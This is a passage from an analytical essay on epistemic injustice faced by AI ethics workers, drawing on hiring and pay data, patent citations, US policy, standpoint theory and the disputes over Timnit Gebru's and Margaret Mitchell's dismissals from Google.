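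Numbers also help a speaker whose listeners are prejudiced against her, because the listeners can check a figure without trusting her. Counting can therefore help correct Dotson's first-order exclusion, where people misjudge who is credible, while entrenching third-order exclusion, where the standard of evidence is itself unfit. Set procedures may protect people in a similar way. Widder cites a 2020 study of staff who thought that raising fairness problems could hurt their careers. Checklists made it easier for them to raise these problems.

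Widder grants most of this. He calls scientific documentation of unequal treatment crucial and cites other counting that helps people, such as efforts to record killings of women. He objects to the rule that numbers outrank everything else, and he proposes technical work that makes its own limits clear. That position is easier to defend than the phrase "in equal and opposite measure", which he doesn't support with any measurement. His evidence that other kinds of knowledge lose standing comes from interviewees who argued from their own experience and failed, but they might also have failed in a company without model cards.

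### Pay and the job market

If companies value ethics more when it looks like engineering, pay should reflect this. Deb Donig, a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, a New York organisation that runs a job board for the field, has sorted its jobs by the tradition they come from. Donig explains in *Navigating the Complex Field of Responsible Tech* that "responsible technology" is the technical tradition, which began in engineering societies in the 1970s and relies on engineers to build less harmful products. "Public interest technology" works through government, regulation and policy. "Ethical technology" comes from philosophy and universities, and leads to research and advisory posts.

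For *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, Donig applied this scheme to 847 advertisements for work on AI ethics, responsible AI or AI safety. The technical jobs typically paid $140,000 to $220,000, about as much as ordinary machine-learning engineering. Governance and compliance jobs paid $120,000 to $180,000. In the ethics category she found many posts that insiders call "ethics theater", with grand titles and little influence, and these paid $85,000 to $120,000.

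Widder's argument would predict the order of these pay ranges, but the ranges don't show how much less employers pay for ethics work itself, because employers generally pay more for scarce technical skills and seniority. Donig recognises ethics theatre partly by the lack of any technical requirement, and notes that many of these posts are junior, with impressive titles. She puts senior ethics posts, such as chief ethics officer, at $180,000 to $250,000 or more.

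Donig's best-known finding, reported in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, is that ethics positions fell from 58 per cent of all responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew to 66 per cent. The remaining ethics jobs were increasingly temporary contracts for advisers with no power over products. According to *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*, her research is based on interviews and more than 5,700 job advertisements.

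These figures are shares of a field that may have grown. Suppose there were 1,000 responsible-technology jobs in 2021, 580 of them in ethics. If the field had stayed the same size, an 8 per cent share in 2025 would mean 80 ethics jobs, a loss of 500. If it had grown to 7,250 jobs, the same share would mean 580 ethics jobs, with no loss. The shares alone can't establish Donig's claim that the field "has largely evaporated".

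The ethics positions she counts include AI ethicists, algorithmic auditors and "diversity specialists", so the fall may partly reflect companies' retreat from diversity programmes. Some of the work may also continue under other job titles. An employer that advertised for an AI ethicist in 2021 might now advertise for an AI governance specialist with much the same duties.

Other data show growing demand. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched job advertisements in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI governance". The phrases appeared in almost no AI-related advertisements in 2019 and in 0.9 per cent by March 2025. In the United States they were most common in legal jobs, where they appeared in 3.5 per cent of AI-related advertisements, and less common in technology jobs. Countries with stricter AI laws did not have higher rates, and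 Hiring Lab suspects that some companies use the phrases to protect their reputation.

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 4.5 million American advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The share asking for skills in ethics or governance rose from around 6 to around 10 per cent, and it held up in 2023 when AI hiring as a whole fell sharply. These figures are far higher than Indeed's because the search covered a much wider range of terms, including "fairness" and "privacy law". Most of the matching jobs were not ethics jobs. A bank's advertisement for a data scientist who knows privacy law would count, and demand for these skills was highest in finance and insurance.

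All three findings can be true if ethics is becoming a small part of many jobs while fewer people specialise in it. Microsoft gave a similar explanation when it laid off one of its ethics teams in 2023, saying it had moved people into its product teams. This can raise the standing of ethics, because ethics staff then take part in design from the start, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted. It can also leave one ethics specialist alone among colleagues with a launch deadline. Widder fears the second outcome, because ethics staff who work apart from each other find it harder to develop their own standards. Job advertisements can't settle which outcome is happening, because they don't show whether the new employee can stop a release.

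### What companies do with the research

Patents are another way to measure how much companies use this kind of knowledge, because an application cites the research behind an invention. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) matched American patents with scientific papers published between 2010 and 2022. The patents cited 7,532 conventional AI papers by company researchers, but only 88 on responsible AI, meaning research on AI's ethical, social and legal side. They also cited 15,236 conventional AI papers and 396 responsible AI papers from universities.

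The raw counts exaggerate the neglect, because there are far fewer responsible AI papers. The sample included roughly 3,500 company papers on responsible AI, found mostly by keyword. Patents cited about 2.5 per cent of these, compared with about 5 per cent of all the companies' papers. For universities, the rates were about 1.3 and 3 per cent. Responsible AI papers were roughly half as likely to be cited in patents as the average paper, and part of that gap may be due to age, since the field is young and patents tend to cite older work.

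Patents also don't capture much of what ethics work achieves. A decision not to release a harmful product produces no patent. IBM made its main fairness software, which offers more than 70 measures of fairness, free for anyone to use.

The subjects companies study are more revealing. The same study compared 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with 10,408 written only by university researchers. Companies concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's output and reducing measurable bias. University researchers wrote more about moral questions, accountability and effects on society, and used human rights terms more often. This fits Widder's view that companies welcome the part of ethics that resembles engineering. But companies mostly employ computer scientists as researchers, who would probably write technical papers even if their managers greatly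 respected moral philosophy.

Companies do take part in AI ethics research. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the field's three leading conferences had at least one company author. But companies' share of papers at those conferences stayed between about 20 and 23 per cent from 2018 to 2022, while their share at the leading conventional AI conferences rose from 29 to 37 per cent.

### American policy since 2025

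Ethics staff in the United States now face political pressure as well. *The Tech DEI Backlash* (2025) lists a series of orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that President Trump signed on 20 and 21 January 2025. The title of one, "Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity", implies that such programmes depart from merit, an idea that the meritocrats Metcalf, Moss and boyd describe would agree with.

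Further orders in July 2025 dealt with AI directly. According to *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), they made federal funding depend on "politically neutral" systems and barred the government from buying models that put ideological agendas before truth and accuracy. People disagree about what counts as political bias, so a company that sells to the government has a reason to avoid anything an official might call politically biased. Fairness tests compare how a product treats people of different races and sexes, so a cautious company might do less of this work or describe it as something else. Before the orders, Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, was avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams because she thought them loaded. She offered to help the teams make a better product instead.

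Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI ethics jobs lost to these policies. Donig's figures cannot provide one, because she reports 2021 and 2025 but not the years between, and some companies were already cutting their responsible AI teams in 2023. The January orders most directly threaten the diversity specialists in her ethics group. The policies could either reduce or increase demand for other ethics staff, since a company that cuts its fairness team may still need people to show that its models meet the new federal conditions.

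The effect is also becoming harder to measure, because companies' diversity figures are growing scarcer as American companies abandon their diversity efforts. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of people who work in AI, notes that these data were always incomplete and that many companies published them only under pressure from campaigners.

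## What happens when a worker argues from her own experience?

Interviews, though usually from one side only, can show how a product team responds when a colleague says that its product goes wrong for people like her. Pay figures and diversity reports can't. Widder's interviews include a case that he describes from the first request to the final product.

### Grey hands

The worker was the only woman of colour on a team developing virtual-reality software. Users wearing the headset saw computer-drawn white hands that followed the movements of their own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that a person with one hand could use. A well-known virtual-reality program already offered both, and her team was working with people the changes could have helped.

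She began with reasons she thought the company would respect, citing papers on the benefits of diversity and arguing that people would come back to an application that included them. When that failed, she talked about using the product herself and seeing hands that were not her colour. She reasoned that if this bothered a developer, it might bother customers more.

She told Widder that her identity made the subject easier to raise but also gave colleagues a way to dismiss her point. She worried that they would treat it as the quirk of an unusual person, or of a woman of colour. She thought she could sometimes seem "intense", and she did not want to "rock the boat too much". The company built neither feature. Somebody told her that "nobody asked for it", and the team made the hands grey, an outcome she disliked and called "colorblind". Widder takes "nobody" to mean no paying customer, which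 left out a developer who had used the product and asked.

Her colleagues seem to have believed her. They could see for themselves that the hands were white, and the change to grey suggests they accepted that white was a poor choice. Dotson's term "testimonial quieting" therefore fits the case badly, because it means failing to recognise a speaker as a knower at all.

Dotson's concept of testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts her own testimony to suit her hearers, partly fits this case, because the worker made her request twice but did not press it. Dotson also requires that the hearers have shown they are not competent to understand what the speaker might say. Their indifference to the papers is weak evidence of that, since they may have understood the argument and thought the work too expensive. J. Y. Lee's anticipatory epistemic injustice is a closer match, because the worker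 held back for fear that colleagues would use her identity against her.

The reply she got looks more like a third-order exclusion, in which the shared ways of knowing are unfit for the task. Counting customers' requests is a sensible way to choose features, but it misses people who never become customers. Suppose 1,000 people try a headset, and 50 of the 200 with dark skin return it without saying why because the white hands put them off. When the company asks its buyers what they would like changed, it hears from none of the 50, and the more people the hands put off, the fewer remain to complain. A manager who checks the requests for unmet demand will find none, like the manager who searched the comment-page firm's logs.

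Two details count against that diagnosis. Another company had already built the feature, so the need was visible to people in the same industry. The request for one-handed controls also failed, although it was based on the people the team was working with, not on the worker's own experience. If the team turned down both, it may have wanted to avoid the work, and one grey hand is probably less work than a choice of colours. To tell an unfit standard from an excuse, we would need to know whether the team ever built things that no customer had asked for and how it answered similar requests from white men. Widder heard only her side, so we can't answer either question from this evidence.

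### How a complainer becomes the problem

Widder explains her caution through the work of Sara Ahmed, a feminist theorist who studied people who had complained of harassment at universities. Ahmed found that "to become a complainer is to become the location of a problem". Officials ask whether the complainer has misread innocent behaviour or is making a fuss, and attention shifts away from the harasser. They also regard people close to the harassment as unable to be objective, so they have the least trust in the people who have seen the most of it.

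Ahmed also found that universities accepted complaints only when the evidence came in an approved form, which varied by complainer. Some had to show hurt, while for others any display of emotion counted against them. Widder sees a similar bind in the virtual-reality case. Impersonal evidence had failed, and personal evidence encouraged the worker's colleagues to focus on her instead of the hands. The comparison is loose, because a harassment complaint accuses somebody and she had accused no one. It fits better when an ethics worker tells engineers that the model they built discriminates.

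Being treated as "the problem" does not depend on identity prejudice. Dave, a white man who had started the AI ethics work at his company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because, if a serious fault came to light around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to act as a whistle-blower without protection. He added that ethics staff often have to tell a team to stop a launch despite being too junior to make that decision. Anyone in his position could be treated this way, but it becomes testimonial injustice only if prejudice also lowers the speaker's credibility.

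Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, thought that the people most committed to ethics work usually belonged to marginalised groups, and that the work "hits differently" for someone who has faced discrimination. She often felt that she had to speak up when something terrible was happening at a company. She attributed some of the antagonism she met to engineers' habit of tearing people down instead of criticising them thoughtfully, which could hurt anyone. But other pushback in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit and of "incel" forums, where men blame women for their own lack of sexual partners. She felt that she was not in a position to shut this down and had to be "very thoughtful and diplomatic and graceful about it".

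Abuse of that kind makes testimonial injustice likely, because people who despise a speaker's race and sex will seldom judge her evidence fairly. The interview doesn't establish that this happened, since engineers can insult a colleague and still fix a fault she has found, and Ali and colleagues do not report what she was arguing for or whether her hearers acted on it.

Her situation is closer to the bind that Berenstain describes, in which refusing to explain politely confirms a stereotype, than to smothering. By her account, she softened her reply to the abuse but did not withhold her findings. Her hearers may also have understood her, because a man can grasp an argument about racism and hate it. Several other interviewees agreed that marginalised people carry more of this pressure. Ali and colleagues warn that it may drive them out of their companies through exhaustion or retaliation,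 though the interviews cannot show how often that happens.

### A discussion among women

Another of Widder's interviewees had arranged a conversation about AI ethics with only women colleagues. She found it different from earlier discussions that included men, who she said "take up space in particular ways". The women treated harm from technology as part of their own lives, whereas other groups had held an "abstract intellectual conversation". She felt able to give more of herself because she assumed that the others shared her outlook. In one recent discussion she raised foreign intervention, partly because her family came from Latin America.

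Her remark about feeling comfortable suggests that women may smother some of their testimony in mixed meetings. Her remark about space suggests, more simply, that the men talked for longer and the women didn't get a turn. A chair could correct the unequal speaking time by sharing it out, but couldn't correct the smothering. Either explanation could be right, because she was comparing a single group with her memory of others. A group whose members assume they agree may also be slower to notice when one of them is mistaken.

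An anthropologist in the study described a different kind of exclusion, in an AI ethics course where students led discussions of news stories. Men signed up to present an article about Google detecting a woman's pregnancy before she knows about it. They talked about periods and pregnancy without any experience of either, and nobody made room for the experience of the women in the class, including the anthropologist, who had given birth. She doesn't describe anyone disbelieving her. The course gave every student the same standing on every subject, and the teacher could have corrected that by asking the class one question.

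Companies sometimes welcome this kind of experience. A team developing a health app that scans the user's body tested the scanner on its own members, who found out how it felt to have a machine measure them. They then wrote a tutorial warning users that the results might shock them and explaining why each measurement mattered. Everyone in the meeting had the relevant experience, and the developer Widder interviewed also described the team's care as a passion for the customer. The virtual-reality worker lacked these advantages because her colleagues did not share her experience or accept that customers wanted the change.

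### Do ethics conferences do better?

One would expect researchers who study the harms of AI to treat experience of those harms with more respect. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse, Young and colleagues examined how people of colour fared at three conferences in 2022: FAccT and AIES, the ethics conferences whose authors Acuna and Liang counted, and NeurIPS, a much larger machine-learning conference with workshops on ethics. Emnet Tafesse, who is Black, attended all three, interviewed 16 attendees and organisers, and received 102 survey responses, 53 of them complete.

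Two complaints came up at all three conferences. One was tokenism, or treating a single person of colour as the representative of everyone like her. The other was that people assumed a researcher of colour must belong to a vulnerable community or be an expert on race. One panel's moderator asked only the panellists of colour about race. An attendee said that in their place she would have replied that she was no expert on intersectionality, the study of how race, sex and other identities combine. She thought people should treat intersectionality as a discipline, and that pressing women of colour to speak about it devalued the work they had actually done.

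This error differs from Herbert Greenleaf's. Suppose a panellist's claims about encryption deserve a credence of 0.9, and her claims about racism in hiring software, which she has never studied, deserve 0.5. A moderator who gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.9 because of her race does her a testimonial injustice on encryption and misleads the audience about hiring.

One interviewee said she had met more racism at FAccT than at any other conference. She would have expected it at NeurIPS, but at FAccT it came from people who had built careers on fairness and thought of themselves as "the good ones". Several other respondents felt more welcome at AIES because of keynote talks by the computer scientists Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rediet Abebe, and one said that the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS felt like home. But NeurIPS held the talks and posters of such groups the day before most of the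 main programme, and few people from outside the groups came.

Some respondents also said that reviewers judged papers by the standards of Western research and rejected critical work that did not fit. That would be a third-order exclusion if the standards are unfit and ordinary reviewing if the papers were weak, and someone would have to read the rejected papers to tell which.

Participants responded to leaflets, emails and tweets about the study, and anyone with a bad experience had more reason to respond. The study had no white respondents for comparison, and only 15 per cent of those surveyed worked in industry. It is better evidence that these things happen at ethics conferences than of how common they are or what happens in companies. Tafesse returned to FAccT in 2023, when it was visibly more inclusive, and heard the worst stories yet. She wondered whether people confided in her because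 they knew about her research.

### What can experience teach?

The moderator treated identity as a qualification, while the virtual-reality team counted experience only when it came from a customer. Standpoint theory is the main philosophical attempt to find a position between these two views.

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole reduce standpoint epistemology to two central claims. People's social position shapes and limits what they know, and a position without power can give them some advantage in knowing. For example, if you are thinking of joining an organisation and want to know whether it is racist, you would do better to ask its members of colour, because they are more likely to have experienced any racism there.

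The case for arguing from experience goes back to Karl Marx, who held that workers understand exploitation better than the people who exploit them. In 1983 the feminist theorist Nancy Hartsock extended it to women, basing her argument on their social position rather than their biology. A woman who steps outside her expected role is penalised, so she can see that people enforce the role. Men gain from the arrangement and can more easily believe that it is natural. Patricia Hill Collins argued that Black women are better placed than white women to recognise women's oppression, because white women's closeness to power can distort their view of their own position.

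Critics replied that women's lives differ too much to produce a single outlook, and that many women accept the usual justifications for their position. Present-day standpoint theorists answer that a standpoint must be achieved, by comparing experiences with others in a similar position and working out together what explains them. Lin Farley's group did this with Carmita Wood's experience. On this account, differences between women are useful because they give the group more to compare.

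Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway connect the theory to objectivity. Harding's "strong objectivity" is stricter than the usual kind because it also requires researchers to examine how their own position affects their work. Haraway rejects the "view from nowhere", the pretence that an observer can see the world without occupying a position in it. She also rejects relativism, the idea that all perspectives are equally good. She argues that everyone sees part of the world from some position, and that admitting this makes it possible to compare and correct the partial views. By this reasoning, "nobody asked for it" also reflected a particular position, that of a company looking at its customers.

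In *Automating Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI, Abeba Birhane (2021) makes the stronger claim that the most reliable knowledge, especially of social and historical injustice, is grounded in lived experience. She follows Collins in distinguishing the knowledge people get from books, at a distance, from the wisdom they get from living. In her view, statistics do not outrank a person's experience, and the groups AI harms most have the authority to recognise the harm. Collins holds that people develop such claims in dialogue with their community, so neither writer has to accept whatever one individual asserts. Widder even calls the sharing of lived experience "the preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics.

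The claim is most convincing about harms that people meet face to face, such as a slur or a pair of white hands, and much less convincing about harms that appear only in the aggregate, such as the errors that *Gender Shades* counted. Birhane acknowledges in her thesis that algorithmic harms may be invisible to both designers and communities. The thesis also includes audits of two large image collections, one of which, Tiny Images, went out of use after the audit. The people in its photographs could not have learned from their own experience how they had been labelled.

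The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression. He argues that they usually have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand it, but that neither reason prevents other people from gaining the same knowledge. A white developer could ask dark-skinned users, read what they have written and think carefully about it. Dror allows one exception, for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. He concludes that privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance because they could have remedied it. If he is right, the virtual-reality team could not excuse itself by saying that only a person of colour could have noticed the problem.

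Walter and Mossner (2026) disagree in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, arguing that the advantage is fundamentally emotional and that some of the knowledge is therefore inaccessible in principle to people in dominant positions. This may only enlarge Dror's exception, because the team could still have found out how many users disliked the hands and why. But feelings affect how serious a problem seems, and a manager with an accurate count could still rank the fault last because he cannot imagine minding it.

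Sodoma, a philosopher who writes about testimony of oppression, argues that hearers should try to understand a speaker by empathising with her, but should not wait until they succeed to accept her claim. A manager who follows this advice could act on a worker's report before succeeding in empathising with her.

Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, agrees with Dror that anyone, marginalised or not, can achieve a marginalised standpoint. But some advantages come only from living in a marginalised position. A white engineer could thus learn to see the fault in a product, though he would start at a disadvantage.

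### Deferring to whoever is in the room

Even if experience can give someone an advantage, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* that simply accepting what she says can harm the people this habit is meant to help. A journalist named Helen once offered him a story she had been planning to write, because he was Black and she was not. But Táíwò was a professor whose Nigerian parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she was imagining. He thinks that if he had, they would probably never have spoken, because the advantages that had made his life different were also the reason she was talking to him.

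Technology companies select their staff at least as narrowly. A Black engineer with a graduate degree may know well how it feels when colleagues talk over her, but have no experience of software that cuts off a family's welfare payments. A company that consults her instead of the family has taken the easier course. Táíwò fears "elite capture", in which the most advantaged members of a group control its agenda. He also doubts that suffering reliably teaches anything, writing that "oppression is not a prep school", since it can damage a person's judgement as easily as improve it.

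Tilton and Toole add that habitual deference harms the people who defer, because they never learn to look for evidence or ask critical questions. People who defer to climate scientists could in principle learn the science but lack the time. Deference to the oppressed, by contrast, often rests on the belief that outsiders can never understand, which gives outsiders a reason to stop trying. Tilton and Toole want the privileged to include marginalised people in an inquiry and to keep inquiring themselves.

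Táíwò's example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had 50 trained scientists, insisted the water was safe and later produced a report that omitted two contaminated samples. Residents worked with independent scientists, gave their neighbours test kits and proved the report fraudulent. By 2020 their campaign was close to winning a $600 million settlement for affected families.

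The residents could sense that something was wrong with their water, and laboratory tests then showed that it contained lead, which nobody can see or smell. Shared identity could not replace either kind of evidence. The emergency manager who oversaw the change of supply was Black, like many of the people it poisoned.

Táíwò argues against deference as a rule, but he grants that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, describes a case in which deferring seems right. He talked to a man, Nick, who had gone without proper food during a long prison sentence, and accepted Nick's moral judgement of it. Nick was speaking about his own life, whereas Helen wanted Táíwò to speak about other people's.

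There can be good reason to ask oppressed people for evidence even when deferring to them fully would be a mistake. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a short essay on how to conduct such inquiries, defends this practice and allows inquirers to use social position as a proxy for qualities they cannot observe. Helen's first guess was reasonable on that view, but she needed to revise it once she knew more about Táíwò. Paciscopi, in *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory*, argues that silencing is especially harmful when the people silenced have, or are inclined to develop, the concepts to explain what is happening. A team that never asks its members about their experience will not learn whether they have those concepts or that inclination.

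The virtual-reality worker did not ask her colleagues to defer to her. She knew better than anyone else in the room whether the white hands bothered her. Her suggestion that customers might mind even more was a guess, and the team could have tested it by showing the headset to people with dark skin. It was up to whoever set the budget to decide whether a choice of colours was worth the cost. The reply that nobody had asked for a choice dismissed her guess without a test.

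## What do the public disputes at Google and Amazon show?

Two philosophers have argued that nobody can show that a particular person suffered testimonial injustice on a particular occasion. That would require establishing that the hearer has an identity prejudice, that he gave the speaker less credibility than she deserved, and that the prejudice caused the shortfall. If the hearer does not know that he is prejudiced, they think nobody can establish any of these with confidence. They think researchers can instead detect a pattern, such as a manager who keeps giving equivalent reports lower ratings when a woman has written them.

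This complicates the claim about AI ethics roles, because the best-known evidence for it is a handful of individual cases. The most famous is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Another is Amazon's 2019 attack on an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. In both disputes, unlike the virtual-reality worker's, each side made public statements that outsiders can compare.

### Can anyone prove a single case?

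Hearers can't report prejudices they don't know they have, so psychologists have tried to measure them indirectly. The best-known method, the Implicit Association Test, times how quickly people sort faces and words, for example when white faces and pleasant words share a key. But the same person's score can change a good deal within weeks, which is a weakness in a test of a lasting trait. The scores also predict behaviour poorly. An analysis of 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, found no evidence that changing people's scores changed their behaviour.

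Establishing the second fact, the credibility deficit, requires a standard for how much belief the speaker deserved. Two unprejudiced people with the same evidence can reasonably differ because one is more cautious or has more to lose by being wrong. The team lead who gave the tester's report a credence of 0.5 may simply be hard to convince. People are also bad at judging whether a stranger is honest. When researchers showed recordings of liars and truth-tellers to 509 people, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, only members of the US Secret Service did better than chance.

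The philosophers illustrate the problem of causation with an example of Fricker's, in which an interviewer distrusts a sincere but very shy person because she seems shifty. Fricker treats this as bad luck. But if the interviewer is a white man and the speaker is a Black woman, he may be judging her manner as he would anyone's, or more harshly, and one interview isn't enough to tell which.

One objection is that this puts an impossible burden of proof on victims, who often recognise the wrong. The philosophers reply that institutions can act on patterns without proving any single case. There is good evidence that doctors dismiss women's pain more often than men's, and a hospital can change its procedures on that basis without finding any individual doctor at fault. This is a sensible policy for hospitals, but it gives little help to an employee with a complaint, because her company can accept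 that prejudice is common and still deny it in each particular case.

Their standard of proof is also higher than a court's. A court hearing a discrimination claim asks which explanation is more probable. It can get the answer wrong, but it bases that answer on how the employer treated other people in the same position, whether the employer departed from its usual procedure and whether its stated reasons hold up.

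Much of the argument also depends on examples involving strangers, in job interviews or courtrooms. The philosophers allow that a person's reputation is a better guide than her manner, but point out that a reputation takes time to form. Colleagues have had that time, and Google's managers, who had worked with Gebru for two years and could read her publications, had far more evidence than the shy woman's interviewer. The evidence for patterns can also be weaker than the argument suggests. The argument relies partly on the 2012 experiment with John's and Jennifer's applications, and the larger repetition reversed that result.

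In each dispute, the company may have acted from prejudice, low regard for this kind of work, fear for its business, or an honest opinion that the work was poor. These motives can combine. Fear for the business differs from the others in that an executive who suppresses a report because it could hurt sales expects other people to believe the report.

### Gebru and Google

Gebru had written *Gender Shades* with Buolamwini and co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru said she had been Google's first Black woman research scientist, and that only two more had joined her among hundreds of researchers.

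In 2020 she wrote a paper with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and two people at the University of Washington, including the linguist Emily Bender. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the cost and energy use of large language models, systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, and about the racism and other prejudice they pick up from the internet. It also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings together likely words without regard to their meaning.

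The conflict began on Thursday 19 November, when a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar a few hours before it started. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who objected to it and why. The company replied that her manager could read her a confidential document, but she could not know who had contributed to it. She spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page response and sent it on Friday, hoping for a conversation "rather than just further orders". On Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names.

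According to Vice, Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained how it had reviewed the work. Otherwise, she said, she would agree a date for leaving. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the message, which urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was held accountable for the results. Google ended her employment on 2 December. By Gebru's account in Fortune (2020), managers told her that the email was "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

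Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored too much relevant research, including later work on more energy-efficient models and recent ways of reducing bias. Dean added that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and had said she would otherwise leave. He wrote that Google accepted her decision to resign.

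Gebru denied resigning. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email account before she returned. She had offered to leave later, with conditions, but Google ended her job immediately and cited an email she had written as a reason. That is a dismissal in the ordinary sense, though her offer made it easier for Google to call it a resignation.

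#### Was the paper the problem?

Reviewers often raise objections like Dean's, and a survey of energy costs that omits efficiency improvements will make the costs look worse. But the draft had 128 references, and Gebru had sent it to more than 30 researchers, including people who built language models and people she expected to disagree. She had a document of their comments to work through before publication. Missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, and she says she asked Kacholia several times whether to add or remove something.

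Google's alternative, taking its five employees' names off the paper, would not have fixed any gap in the argument. A company may reasonably keep its name off a paper it considers weak, but the offer suggests that Google objected less to the paper's contents than to its own staff endorsing them. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Gebru, by then outside Google, kept her name on it and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", but the other three Google authors left theirs off.

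On the deadline, members of the Ethical AI team replied that the two-week rule was rarely treated as a rule. They published an analysis of internal approvals in which most had come just before the deadline and many after it. The analysis suggests that Google enforced a requirement for this paper that it commonly overlooked for others, but it does not show whether the reason was the paper's subject, its authors or both.

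People still disagree about whether language models are "stochastic parrots", but the answer wouldn't settle how Google should have treated the paper that introduced the term, because how much a speaker deserves to be believed depends on the evidence available when she speaks.

#### Money and status

Considerable evidence supports the commercial explanation. Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, notes that the models the paper criticised were involved in almost every English query on Google. Gebru said the company had previously watered down her team's results after conversations with its public relations and policy staff. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked several authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. That policy applied to researchers of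 any race or sex.

The main weakness of this explanation is that much of the paper summarised problems already in print, and Google was willing to let the outside authors publish it. Perhaps it mattered who wrote it, because criticism of language models from the leaders of Google's own ethics team would carry unusual weight with journalists and regulators. If executives reasoned like that, they recognised Gebru's credibility with the public even as they overruled her inside the company.

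Low regard for ethics work explains less of Gebru's dispute with Google than one might expect. Other Google teams inundated her team with requests, the company had paid for it to hire social scientists, and it had grown to about 12 people. She found senior leaders in Google's cloud business very supportive. She thought the trouble came from certain vice-presidents who did not respect her team's expertise. In her email to the list, she wrote that the only thing that counted at Google was "levels", the company's grades of seniority. A vice-president who overrules a researcher because he outranks her might do the same to a junior engineer outside ethics.

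#### Evidence of prejudice

The best evidence of prejudice came before the paper. When Gebru was about to become a manager, people at Google raised "concerns" that she seemed unhappy and asked whether she understood that managers could be fired and had to represent the company. She asked everyone else who had become a manager at her level, and none had faced anything similar.

Hardly any other account of ethics work contains a like-for-like comparison such as this. But it is Gebru's report of what others told her, and they differed from her in more than race and sex. Her email also described an earlier dispute in which she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google. A nervous company might have asked a white man with the same history the same questions. Even so, the concern about her unhappiness resembles what Ahmed found in universities, where people who complain are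 treated as the problem. Gebru says that nobody proposed to look into why she was unhappy.

She also took the secret feedback as a sign of how Google treated people like her, and asked colleagues whether they had ever heard of anyone getting comments on a paper that way. After her departure, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that Google would look at how it de-escalated conflicts. She heard the stereotype of the angry Black woman in this, which also threatens Amina in Berenstain's example. Pichai may have meant only that managers had handled the dispute badly, which was hard to deny by then.

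However, the instruction to retract the paper or remove their names applied to all five Google authors, three of whom were men. Google did not dismiss the men, but none of them is known to have given it an ultimatum. A company that disliked being challenged would have reacted to Gebru's ultimatum whatever her race. Prejudice could still have made the executives quicker to see defiance or less willing to talk, but what they wrote doesn't show whether it did.

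Dotson's concept, epistemic oppression, suits the case better than Fricker's because it requires persistent exclusion but does not require anyone to have disbelieved Gebru. She complained that she couldn't find out what standard Google had used to judge her paper or who had applied it, and that she couldn't argue with them. Her exclusion is well documented, but the evidence that it was persistent comes mainly from her account of the earlier, watered-down papers.

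#### What Gebru says now

Two weeks after losing her job, Gebru said she was still trying to work out what had happened and doubted that it was "just about this paper". By 2026 she was more definite, and her Mastodon profile attributes the loss of her job to both her writing on the dangers of language models and her efforts to raise awareness of discrimination at work. The summary of an August interview in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) mentions only the paper.

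Gebru may have learned more since 2020, or she may have simplified the story in retelling it. Her memoir is due in February 2027, under the same title as the interview. She now asks for a change in who pays for research. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she described AI as "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that its incentives should not come from companies or the military.

### Mitchell, and the men Google dismissed

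Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, about a month after locking her out of its systems. She had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using a program to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

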